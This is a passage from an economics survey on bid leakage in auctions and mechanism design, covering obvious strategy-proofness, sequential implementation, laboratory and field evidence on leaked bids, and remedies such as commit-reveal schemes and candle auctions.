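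A second example shows that correlated preferences are not essential. The players' preferences are independent, but they report in random order and see earlier requests without knowing who made them. There are 8 units to divide. Players 1 to 3 almost always want 2.5 and never want less, while player 4 almost always wants nothing. If the first request is for 3, the high-demand players conclude that it came from player 4. They then expect only large requests to follow, so they think they have nothing to lose by exaggerating. A player who wants 3 and reports first therefore asks for 2.9, which she almost certainly gets. Asking for 3 would get her 2.67, 2.75 or 3, with nearly equal probabilities.

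For a fixed, known order, Schummer and Velez proved that two conditions rule out unwanted equilibria. The rule must not be bossy, and every type a player could have must remain possible whatever the other players' types are. Every sequential equilibrium then gives the same payoffs as honesty, and honesty is optimal for each player in that equilibrium. For a random order, all players must also have the same set of possible types, and a player's payoff must not depend on which of the others made which report.

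The proof starts with the last player. Reporting honestly is one of her best replies, so any other best reply gives her the same payoff. Because the rule is non-bossy, switching between these replies doesn't change anyone else's payoff either. Earlier players can therefore treat her as honest, and the proof repeats the argument for each of them, working backward. The proof fails if a player rules out the true types of those still to report, as player 2 does in the example.

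Independent types satisfy the condition for a fixed order. The condition fails if one player knows that two others are siblings with identical tastes, because the first sibling's report then reveals the second's. This matters to some authorities that collect preferences over time. The school district of Wake County, North Carolina, has let parents see aggregate figures on the choices already submitted, and some Estonian municipalities have listed individual families' kindergarten preferences on a public website.

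### Obvious dominance and gradual reports

In these examples, honesty stops being a dominant strategy once other players can react to a report. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, introduced a stricter condition that does not have this weakness. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where a player might first depart from it,

the worst outcome she could get by following it ≥ the best outcome she could get by departing from it.

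A player's strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where she might first deviate from it, the worst outcome she could get by following it is at least as good as the best she could get by deviating. The worst and best outcomes allow for everything the other players might do, given what she knows at that point. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy.

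Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the item at $10. Bidding $10 is dominant but not obviously dominant, because she might lose and get nothing, while a bid of $11 might win at a very low price. In an ascending auction, she decides at each price whether to stay, and staying until the price reaches $10 is obviously dominant. Below $10, quitting gives her zero, and staying until $10 gives her at least zero. Above $10, quitting gives her zero, and staying can give her no more than that.

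The two auctions are strategically equivalent if each bidder only chooses when to quit, so obvious dominance depends on the game tree. Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same behaviour by the others. To see that bidding $10 is dominant, the bidder has to reason case by case. For example, if a bid of $11 would win at $8, so would a bid of $10. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if someone who cannot reason this way could recognise it as dominant. He also compared three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory, with both mechanisms in each pair implementing the same rule. In every pair, subjects played their dominant strategy more often in the obviously strategy-proof version.

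In a direct mechanism with simultaneous reports, honesty is usually not obviously dominant, because each player has to choose before she learns anything. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, an early version of a paper by Pycia and Troyan (2023), studies a rule in which players take objects in a random order. If they choose in turn from what is left, picking their favourite is obviously dominant. If they all submit rankings at once, honesty is still dominant but not obviously so. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c might get c by being honest, and might get b by ranking b first if the order or the others' rankings were different.

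Obvious dominance also protects better against leaks. It requires that the worst outcome a player can get by following the strategy be at least as good as the best she can get by departing from it. These extremes already allow for any reaction by the others, including reactions to seeing her move. Extra information for the player herself can only remove some of the outcomes being compared, so an obviously dominant strategy remains obviously dominant under every pattern of leakage. Other equilibria can remain too. In an ascending auction, for example, a bidder who is certain that her rival will outlast her loses nothing by quitting at once.

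If seeing more never hurts, the designer may as well make every move public. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, used this fact to prove a new revelation principle. In what they call a gradual revelation mechanism:

- One player moves at a time, and everyone sees every move.
- Nobody moves twice in a row.
- Every move is a choice between at least two actions.
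- With each move, a player narrows down the set of types she might have.
- A player who can already settle everything that matters to her does so, and reveals her type completely.

An obviously strategy-proof mechanism can implement a rule if and only if a gradual revelation mechanism can implement it with honesty as an obviously dominant strategy. The ascending auction has essentially this form, because a bidder who stays in reveals only that her value is above the current price. In this version of the revelation principle, players still report truthfully, but they do so gradually rather than in a single simultaneous report.

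*A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2020) extended the result to rules that involve chance. The administrator picks a game at random, and the players then take turns making public announcements about their private information.

*Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) points out that dominance and obvious dominance are the same in a round-table mechanism. When all moves are public, the other players could respond to an honest announcement in the way that is worst for the speaker, and to a lie in the way that is best for her. A strategy that is dominant even against such responses has to be obviously dominant. Under the uniform rule, honesty is dominant when players report simultaneously but not when they report publicly in turn, which is why the rule can go wrong in the sequential game.

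Few rules meet this standard. Median voting with three or more voters does not. The first voter's honest vote might lead to the outcome she likes least if everyone else opposes her, while a dishonest vote might lead to her favourite if everyone else supports it. For the same reason, a vote between two options is obviously strategy-proof under unanimity but not under majority rule. Bade and Gonczarowski also proved that no efficient auction of two or more goods in which losers pay nothing is obviously strategy-proof. Suppose a bidder enters an ascending auction for a bottle of wine and then another for a violin. If she drops out of the first auction early, the others might let her have the violin for nothing, whereas if she stays in, she might win neither. A designer who insists on obvious dominance therefore gives up many leakage-proof rules, since ordinary dominance in the simultaneous game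 is enough to make a rule leakage-proof.

The new principle also leaves the designer with more work, because she still has to find the right order of questions. Under the original principle, she only has to check a list of inequalities. In *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, Xiong (2024) derived a test for obvious dominance that uses only the players' preferences and the rule itself. He also proved that sequential games can implement no more than simultaneous ones under perfect Bayesian equilibrium or ordinary dominance. This is true for perfect Bayesian equilibrium because an inequality that holds after everything a player might have learned also holds on average. The comparison between a worst case and a best case in obvious dominance does not carry over in this way. Xiong's equivalence assumes that simultaneous reports stay private. In Myerson's trading example, where reports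 might not stay private, the traders did better by speaking in turn.

### Mechanisms meant to have only good equilibria

In the basic version of Maskin's theory of such mechanisms, all the players know the state of the world θ, which includes everyone's preferences, but the designer does not. His condition on a rule f, now called Maskin monotonicity, is that if f(θ) = a, and a does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′, then f(θ′) = a.

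Only monotonic rules can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Suppose a game that implements the rule has an equilibrium leading to outcome a in state θ. If a does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes to θ′, no deviation becomes attractive. The same strategies remain an equilibrium, so the rule must allow a in θ′ too.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of a good worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Buyer and seller both know the quality, but no court can verify it. The designer wants them always to trade at a price equal to the good's value to the buyer. This rule is not monotonic. If quality changes from low to high, getting the good for 10 does not fall in the buyer's ranking, and the seller cares only about the money. A monotonic rule would therefore have to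 keep the price at 10, but the designer's rule raises it to 14.

In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed how to implement such rules with moves in sequence. In the example, their mechanism works like this:

1. The buyer announces the quality. If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, in which case he pays 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller receives the 6 and the fine.
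4. If he refuses, the seller also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

If quality is high, a buyer who has lied and is challenged prefers to buy, because buying gives him 14 − 6 = 8 and the coin toss gives him 7. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging, instead of 10 by accepting the lie. The lie leaves the buyer with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while honesty gives him zero. If quality is low, he would refuse the offer, because the coin toss gives him 5 and buying gives him 10 − 6 = 4. A challenge would then cost the seller money, so she accepts an honest report of "low". Honesty is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

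Because monotonicity fails, the game also has a bad Nash equilibrium. When quality is high, the buyer says "low" and plans to refuse the offer of 6, so the seller does not challenge him. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the buyer would lose 1 by refusing.

Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if the players are almost certain of the quality. Each receives a signal, and the buyer's is much more accurate. Suppose that both qualities are equally likely, and that the seller's signal is wrong about 1 per cent of the time and the buyer's about 0.01 per cent. If the buyer were always honest, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude by Bayes' rule that quality was 99.5 per cent likely to be low (an original calculation from the published signal probabilities). She would not challenge him, because she would expect him to refuse the offer. But then a buyer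 with a high signal could say "low" and pay 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, and making the errors smaller does not restore it.

Their second result is that if any mechanism with finitely many states and strategies implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, arbitrarily small doubts about the state can create a bad sequential equilibrium. The doubts make a previously empty threat credible. In the example, a buyer who takes an unexpected challenge as evidence of low quality has good reason to refuse the offer, and a seller who expects this does not challenge. As in Schummer and Velez's example, the problem comes from what a player infers from a surprising move.

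In the wider class of Moore–Repullo mechanisms, players remain honest under such doubts only if honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism for the same rule. This result also bears on a dispute about why firms own assets. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership protects people who invest when contracts cannot depend on facts that no court can verify. Maskin and Jean Tirole later answered that a three-stage mechanism could make contracts depend on such facts, but small doubts about those facts weaken their argument.

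Designers can do better if they allow for private information from the start. Baliga (1999), in *Implementation in Economic Environments with Incomplete Information*, proved that several stages of play can eliminate the bad sequential equilibria of any incentive-compatible rule if players' preferences differ enough between types. Mackenzie and Zhou (2022) studied mechanisms in which players take turns choosing from menus of possible assignments. They found conditions under which the right outcome results whenever all players' strategies satisfy a strengthened form of dominance, one that also applies at points of the game the players were not expected to reach.

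### Assuming the best equilibrium

Whitmeyer proved that, even when reports are private, the original revelation principle depends on the assumption that players will play the designer's favourite equilibrium. In the simplest version of his construction, two players have independent types, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The designer wants the outcome to match their types, and the direct mechanism turns their reports into the outcome. Each player gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest and also for both to lie.

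The designer can solve this by adding a third message, C, for each player. A player's payoffs are then:

| | Other is honest | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Lie** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **C** | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C is always better than lying, so nobody lies. If nobody lies, honesty is always better than sending C, so honesty is the only equilibrium and nobody sends C. No direct mechanism can make honesty the only equilibrium, because each player has only two possible reports and needs both to convey her type, which leaves no report to serve as C. If the designer gives any weight to the bad equilibria, she prefers the mechanism with the extra message, and she would miss it by searching only among direct mechanisms.

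Whitmeyer proved that the principle can also fail when the designer does not know the prior, even if she assumes the players will play the best equilibrium, because honesty may be optimal under one possible prior but not under another. The players know the prior, so asking them to report it too would solve the problem.

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describes how large the loss can be in trade between one buyer and one seller. In one game, a coin toss decides which of them names a price, and the other accepts or rejects it. Under any prior, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game achieves at least half the gains from trade of the best mechanism for that prior. No direct mechanism that keeps both traders honest under every prior can guarantee any fixed share of those gains. In Myerson's trading example, the coin toss yields expected gains of 30, compared with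 33.33 for the best private plan (an original calculation), but nothing can leak because the offer is public.

Results about leakage also usually show only that a desired equilibrium exists. A designer who relies on a leakage-proof mechanism therefore has to assume that the players will choose the equilibrium in which they ignore what leaks. A leak can make that assumption less plausible. In the second-price auction, for example, if bidder 2 sees that bidder 1's bid exceeds his value, he gains no more by bidding his value than by giving up.

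Whitmeyer shows how to remove unwanted equilibria when reports are private, provided that types are independent, values are private and the designer can use payments of any size. She starts with a direct mechanism in which honesty is strictly best and adds side bets between the players to its payments. If each player has two equally likely types, for example, player 1 might win a large sum from player 2 when their reports match and lose the same sum when they differ. If one player is honest, the bet is fair whatever the other reports, so it does not affect the honest equilibrium. But if one player reports either type more than half the time, the other can profit from the bet. With large enough stakes, only honest reporting remains an equilibrium.

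This remedy works only if player 2 cannot see player 1's report before making his own. If he can, he can choose the opposite report and win the bet every time, like a player who sees the other's coin in matching pennies. The payments that remove the bad equilibria when reports are private would then also remove the good one.

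## Leaks in real markets and the attempts to stop them

In theory, a leaked bid lowers the seller's revenue in a first-price auction but does no harm in a second-price auction if the bidder who sees it ignores it. The best tests of these predictions come from the laboratory, where researchers decide who sees what. Studies of real markets mostly show that leaks occur and people exploit them or try to avoid them.

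### Leaked bids in the laboratory

Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2020), in *Auctions with Leaks About Early Bids*, ran three sessions of first-price auctions and three of second-price auctions, with 32 students in each session. Each auction had two bidders, whose values were independent and equally likely to be any amount between 20 and 120. Both knew the chance that the second bidder would see the first bid before bidding. Whenever a leak was possible, the second bidder made one bid without seeing the first and another after seeing it, and a random draw decided which one counted.

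The first-price auctions had these average results:

| Chance of a leak | Seller's revenue | First bidder's gain | Second bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.71 | 12.28 | 13.13 |
| ¼ | 56.57 | 12.13 | 17.50 |
| ½ | 53.27 | 9.99 | 20.80 |
| ¾ | 52.67 | 8.95 | 20.59 |

With uniformly distributed values, the first bidder should bid the same whatever the chance of a leak, and the students did. Revenue should fall by 6.25 as the chance rises from 0 to ¾ (an original calculation from the published formula), and it fell by 6.04. Revenue was higher than predicted throughout, because the students bid more than bidders who cared only about average earnings would have. When second bidders saw the first bid and could win at a profit, they did so in 619 of 633 cases, usually by bidding at most one unit more than the first bidder.

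In a second-price auction, a second bidder who sees a first bid above his value can choose what the winner pays, because his losing bid sets the price. He can bid honestly, at his value. He can also bid just below the first bid out of spite, so that the winner pays nearly all she offered, or close to zero out of generosity, so that she pays almost nothing. First bidders bid below their values if they expect spite and above them if they expect generosity. With values between 0 and 1 and a ¾ chance of a leak, revenue is 18 per cent lower in the spiteful equilibrium than in the honest one, and 56 per cent lower in the generous one (an original calculation from the published formulas).

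The students reacted to what they saw. About 20 per cent of their losing bids were within one unit of their own value, 25 per cent were within one unit of the first bid, and 16 per cent were close to zero. But leaks had no significant effect on revenue, on either bidder's gains or on efficiency. The losing bids were, on average, about halfway between the lowest possible value and the first bid. The best response to such rivals is to bid roughly one's value, which is what first bidders did.

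The second-price auction therefore withstood leaks because spiteful and generous bids happened to offset each other, which is not how a leakage-proof equilibrium withstands them. Such bids might not offset each other among firms that gain from hurting their rivals. Without leaks, the first-price auction earned 6.38 more than the second-price auction, but when the chance of a leak was ¾, their revenues did not differ significantly.

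### Dealers who see their customers' bids

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know who saw which bid. Canadian Treasury auctions are an exception, because their rules let some bidders see others' bids. The Bank of Canada sells government bonds and bills in sealed auctions in which winners pay what they bid. Only authorised dealers can submit bids, so other investors, called customers, must bid through a dealer, who sees their bids while preparing his own. *Informational Advantage and Information Structure* notes that some bidders in US Treasury auctions have the same advantage.

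*Order Flow and the Formation of Dealer Bids* (Hortacsu and Sareen, 2005) uses a record of every bid and every revision. The average auction had about 18 dealers and 9 customers. Most bids arrived in the last ten minutes, and dealers entered their own bids seconds after their customers'. When customers revised their bids, their dealers tended to revise in the same direction. Dealers with more customers also bid closer to the price at which the auction cleared, so they overpaid by less.

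Some customers seem to protect themselves by bidding so late that their dealer has little time to react. The indirect evidence for this is that dealers miss the deadline more often than customers do. One dealer would have received $398 million more of a security if his late bid had counted. Some large customers split their bids among several dealers, especially in bond auctions, where the information appears to be worth more. Others have a long-term relationship with one dealer and send that dealer their most informative bids, perhaps in return for favours.

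A dealer can learn from a customer's bid how much competition to expect and what the security is worth. Hortaçsu and Kastl (2012), in *Valuing Dealers' Informational Advantage*, tested for both and found evidence only that dealers learn about competition. They estimated that this information accounts for 13 to 27 per cent of dealers' expected profits. The estimate depends on a model of how dealers bid. It measures the leak's value to dealers and does not measure how much the government would gain if customers could bid directly.

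That question may be growing more important. Allen, Hortaçsu and colleagues found in *Entry and Exit in Treasury Auctions* (2026) that dealers have been leaving these auctions and hedge funds have been entering them. If the hedge funds bid as customers, the remaining dealers see a larger share of the demand.

### Bidding too late for a reply

A bidder can also wait to bid until rivals have no time to react. In 1999, eBay and Amazon both ran second-price auctions that lasted several days. A bidder entered the most she was willing to pay, and the site raised her bid only as far as needed to keep her in the lead. Everyone could see the current price. An eBay auction ended at a fixed time, but an Amazon auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

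Suppose a rival values an item at 60, but starts with a limit of 20 and raises it whenever someone outbids him. A bidder who values the item at 50 will lose if she enters 50 early. If she enters it in the last few seconds on eBay, she will win at slightly more than 20. On Amazon, the rival would have time to respond.

*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 auctions of computers and antiques on eBay with 240 on Amazon. Someone bid in the last minute in 89 of the eBay auctions but in only one of the Amazon auctions. Experienced bidders bid later than others on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon. Late bids on eBay were more common for antiques than for computers. Antiques experts have an additional reason to wait, because other bidders can infer from an expert's early bid that a piece is genuine.

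Bidders who wait risk bidding too late. Of the late bidders who answered a survey, 86 per cent said that at least once they had started to enter a bid but the auction closed before it arrived.

Because buyers and sellers choose which site to use, the ending rule may not be the only cause of these differences. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) therefore assigned people to different rules at random. Under every rule, about 40 per cent of bidders bid late in the first auction. By the eighteenth, the share had fallen to about 10 per cent under Amazon's rule. Under eBay's rule, it had risen to 80 per cent when late bids were certain to arrive and to 50 per cent when one in five got lost.

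These studies support the theory's assumption that bidders change their behaviour when others can react to it. They are not about leaks in the strict sense, since both sites showed the price on purpose. Häfner and colleagues suggest that leakage-proof auctions could also avoid the inefficiency that last-minute bidding causes.

### Corrupt officials, fast traders and open networks

When an official leaks bids illegally, researchers have to infer the leak from the bids. In many Russian procurement auctions, firms submit sealed offers and the lowest wins. An official who tells a favoured firm the rival offers leaves a recognisable pattern, in which the firm bids last, close to the deadline, and only slightly below the lowest rival offer.

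Andreyanov, Davidson and Korovkin, in *Detecting Auctioneer Corruption*, studied 4.3 million auctions held between 2011 and 2016. They looked for an unusually strong link between bidding last and winning, and found signs of corruption in more than 10 per cent of cases. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), in *Stealed-bid Auctions*, used machine learning on about 600,000 auctions. They treated losing firms as honest, since these presumably had no inside information, and looked for winners who behaved in ways that losers did not. They estimated that leaks affected 9 per cent of auctions and raised prices by 1.5 per cent overall. If the whole increase came from the affected auctions, their prices were about 17 per cent higher (this report's calculation).

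The 9 per cent figure is uncertain, because winners can differ from losers even in honest auctions. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 per cent from the same research. Both studies find leaks by assuming that a firm with inside information behaves as theory predicts, so they can estimate how common leaks are but cannot test that prediction.

Other leaks happen without a corrupt insider. On financial exchanges, traders with faster connections see new orders and respond before others can. Some place their computers next to the exchange and connect them by dedicated optical fibre.

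A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions, added in batches called blocks. Pending transactions wait in an open network, where anyone can inspect them and try to get a competing transaction in first, which is called front-running. In a first-price auction on a blockchain, slower bidders are in the same position as a bidder whose rival can see her bid and match it.

A trader who can bid later than others has an advantage even if their bids are hidden. Paradigm's *Timing Advantages in Onchain Auctions* (2025) considers two bidders, Alice and Bob, who want an asset whose market price keeps changing. Bob can bid later than Alice, so he knows more about the price. If there is no reserve price, his expected profit equals the value of an exchange option, which is the right to swap one asset for another if the second turns out to be worth more. This value depends on how much the price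 fluctuates and how much longer Bob can wait.

### Keeping bids secret

One way to stop leaks is to restore the secrecy that the theory assumes. A commit-then-reveal auction does this without anyone having to guard the bids:

1. Each bidder combines her bid with a long random number, computes a short code from the two, and publishes only the code.
2. When the deadline has passed, she reveals the bid and the random number.
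3. Anyone can compute the code again and check that she has not changed her bid.

Nobody can work out the bid from the code, so bidders need not trust the auctioneer to keep their bids secret. They do have to trust the network to record their messages in time, and the auction needs a way to make everyone reveal. Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 commits to bids of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 under different names. If her rival reveals a bid of 34, she can reveal only her bid of 40. Information then leaks when bids are revealed instead of when they are submitted. A deposit that bidders lose if they stay silent can discourage this. The published codes also show how many bids there are and when they arrived.

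Canidio and Danos (2022), in *Commit-Reveal Schemes Against Front-Running Attacks*, modelled such a scheme on a blockchain. It requires two messages instead of one and causes a delay. According to the full version, *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, it prevents the most severe attacks but still lets honest users compete for an early place in the block. Even when some attacks remain possible, honest users benefit because attackers compete less with one another.

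Other cryptographic auctions hide the bids during the sale, then let everyone verify them, or at least their ranking. Häfner and colleagues cite work by Parkes, Rabin, Shieber and Thorpe (2008) and more recent versions for blockchains. They regard their own approach as complementary because it removes the incentive to use a leaked bid, whereas these auctions hide the bids.

They treat work on privacy-preserving mechanisms separately, including Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski (2005) and Gao and Tang (2026), because its concern is that players' types may leak. An auction can raise one concern without the other. A firm that bids its true value in a second-price auction loses nothing if a rival sees the bid during the sale, but the rival may use this information in their next negotiation.

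Encryption also has practical limits. Häfner (2021), in *Research Update*, a post for the developers of the Polkadot blockchain, notes that cryptographic schemes need either a lot of computation or several actions from each bidder. The schemes fail completely when the bidder is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, because anyone can read its code and learn its value and strategy before it bids.

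### Making a leak worth less

A designer who cannot hide bids can try to reduce what others gain by seeing them. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed that financial exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and processes them together, so a trader gains nothing by reacting faster than others within the interval.

A trader who knows when a batch will close might still gain by waiting until just before then. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) describes how some exchanges make the closing time unpredictable. The London Stock Exchange adds a random period of up to 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions, and the periodic auctions run by the exchange operator Cboe can close at any time within 100 milliseconds.

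Some blockchain systems try to record transactions in the order they arrive, so that nobody can jump the queue. *On Frontrunning Risks in Batch-Order Fair Systems for Blockchains* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) examines the front-running that may still be possible in such systems. *A Solomonic Solution to Blockchain Front-Running* (Gans) deals with a narrower problem, in which front-runners claim a payment that someone else has earned. In Gans's mechanism, all claimants report simultaneously, and the threat that nobody will be paid makes false claims unprofitable.

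A candle auction also ends at a random time. In the original version, which dates back at least to fourteenth-century France, people could bid until a candle went out. The highest bidder at that moment won and paid her bid. Häfner and Stewart (2021), in *Blockchains, Front-Running, and Candle Auctions*, studied a modern version with two bidders, one of whom always sees the other's bid before making his own.

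A two-round example, which is an original calculation, shows how this works. Both values are equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In each round, bidder 1 makes a bid and bidder 2 can match it, in which case he takes the lead. A coin toss then decides which round counts. Bidder 2 matches in the first round if his value is high enough, because he would otherwise lose whenever that round counts. If he does not match, bidder 1 knows that her bid is already high enough and leaves it there. If he does, she raises it. With a value of v, and bids b₁ and b₂ in the two rounds, her expected payoff is

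b₁(v − b₁) + ½(b₂ − b₁)(v − b₂).

Her best bids are 3v/7 and 5v/7. The seller's expected revenue is 0.265, compared with 0.25 if the auction ends at a known time and both bidders wait until the last moment. Bidder 1's expected payoff rises from 0.083 to 0.095. Häfner and Stewart proved that, when there are many rounds and each is equally likely to count, both figures approach those of a second-price auction, which in this example are 1/3 for the seller and 1/6 for bidder 1. The object also goes to the bidder who values it more.

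The distribution of ending times matters. As Häfner explains, a real candle almost never goes out early, so people waited to bid until the flame began to flicker. Computers can make an early end much more likely.

Polkadot and its sister network Kusama used candle auctions to allocate slots to projects that wanted to connect to them. Gehrlein, Häfner and Oechssler (2025) examined 70 of these auctions, held between June 2022 and August 2024. On average, the winning bid was 84 per cent of the bid that would have won at the very end on Polkadot, and 78 per cent on Kusama. Their efficiency measure, which compares the winner's highest bid with that final bid, was 97 per cent on Polkadot and 90 per cent on Kusama. These figures rely on bids as a guide to what the slots were worth, and do not show how another type of auction would have performed.

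The same researchers therefore ran an experiment with 162 students, who bid in groups of three under a random close, a fixed close, or a close that late bids pushed back. Revenue and efficiency did not differ significantly among the three rules, although bidders less often agreed to collude under the random close. An earlier study, *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values*, found that sellers did better with a random close than with a fixed one when the object was worth the same to every bidder. The 2025 experiment gave no bidder a speed advantage, so it did not test the prediction that a random close protects slower bidders.

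### Hidden bids and trust in the seller

Bids in a candle auction rise over time, so the seller wants the auction to end late. Bidders must trust that she has not chosen the ending time herself. At early candle auctions, people tried to put out the flame by coughing. Häfner notes that modern cryptography can generate random numbers that everyone can verify and nobody can alter.

Secrecy creates a larger problem in a sealed second-price auction, where a seller who reads the bids can enter a false one just below the highest. Measures that hide bids from rivals can therefore make it easier for the seller to cheat. If a bidder is a smart contract, the seller can do this without reading any bids, because the contract's code reveals how much it values the item.

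*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) reports a laboratory test with 285 subjects. If bidders expect an auctioneer to overstate the second-highest bid whenever she can, theory predicts that they will bid half their value, as in a first-price auction. Subjects bid more than half their value in 89 per cent of cases, but they also did so in 86 per cent of cases in a first-price auction. The excess may therefore reflect the overbidding common in experiments rather than misplaced trust in the auctioneer.

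The most common auctions differ in which of these dangers they avoid:

| Auction | Can a rival profit from a leaked bid? | Can the seller raise the price by inventing a rival bid? | Is it a dominant strategy to bid one's value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | yes | no | no |
| Sealed second-price | no | yes | yes |
| Ascending, against honest rivals | no | yes, but she may fail to sell | yes, by staying in up to one's value |
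| Dutch, one bidder at a time | no | no | no |

In an ascending auction, the seller can pretend that another bidder is still competing, but she does not know when the real bidder will quit, so she may be left with the object. The winner of a sealed first-price auction pays what she bid, so the seller cannot overcharge her, but a dishonest official can still show her bid to a favoured rival.

Häfner and colleagues distinguish their work from research on credible auctions by Akbarpour and Li (2020) and by Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), which studies sellers who cannot fully commit to their own rules. In Russian procurement, this problem and leakage occur together because the person running the auction is the source of the leak.

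A public Dutch auction protects bidders from rivals who see their bids and from a seller who invents bids, but it does not give them a dominant strategy.
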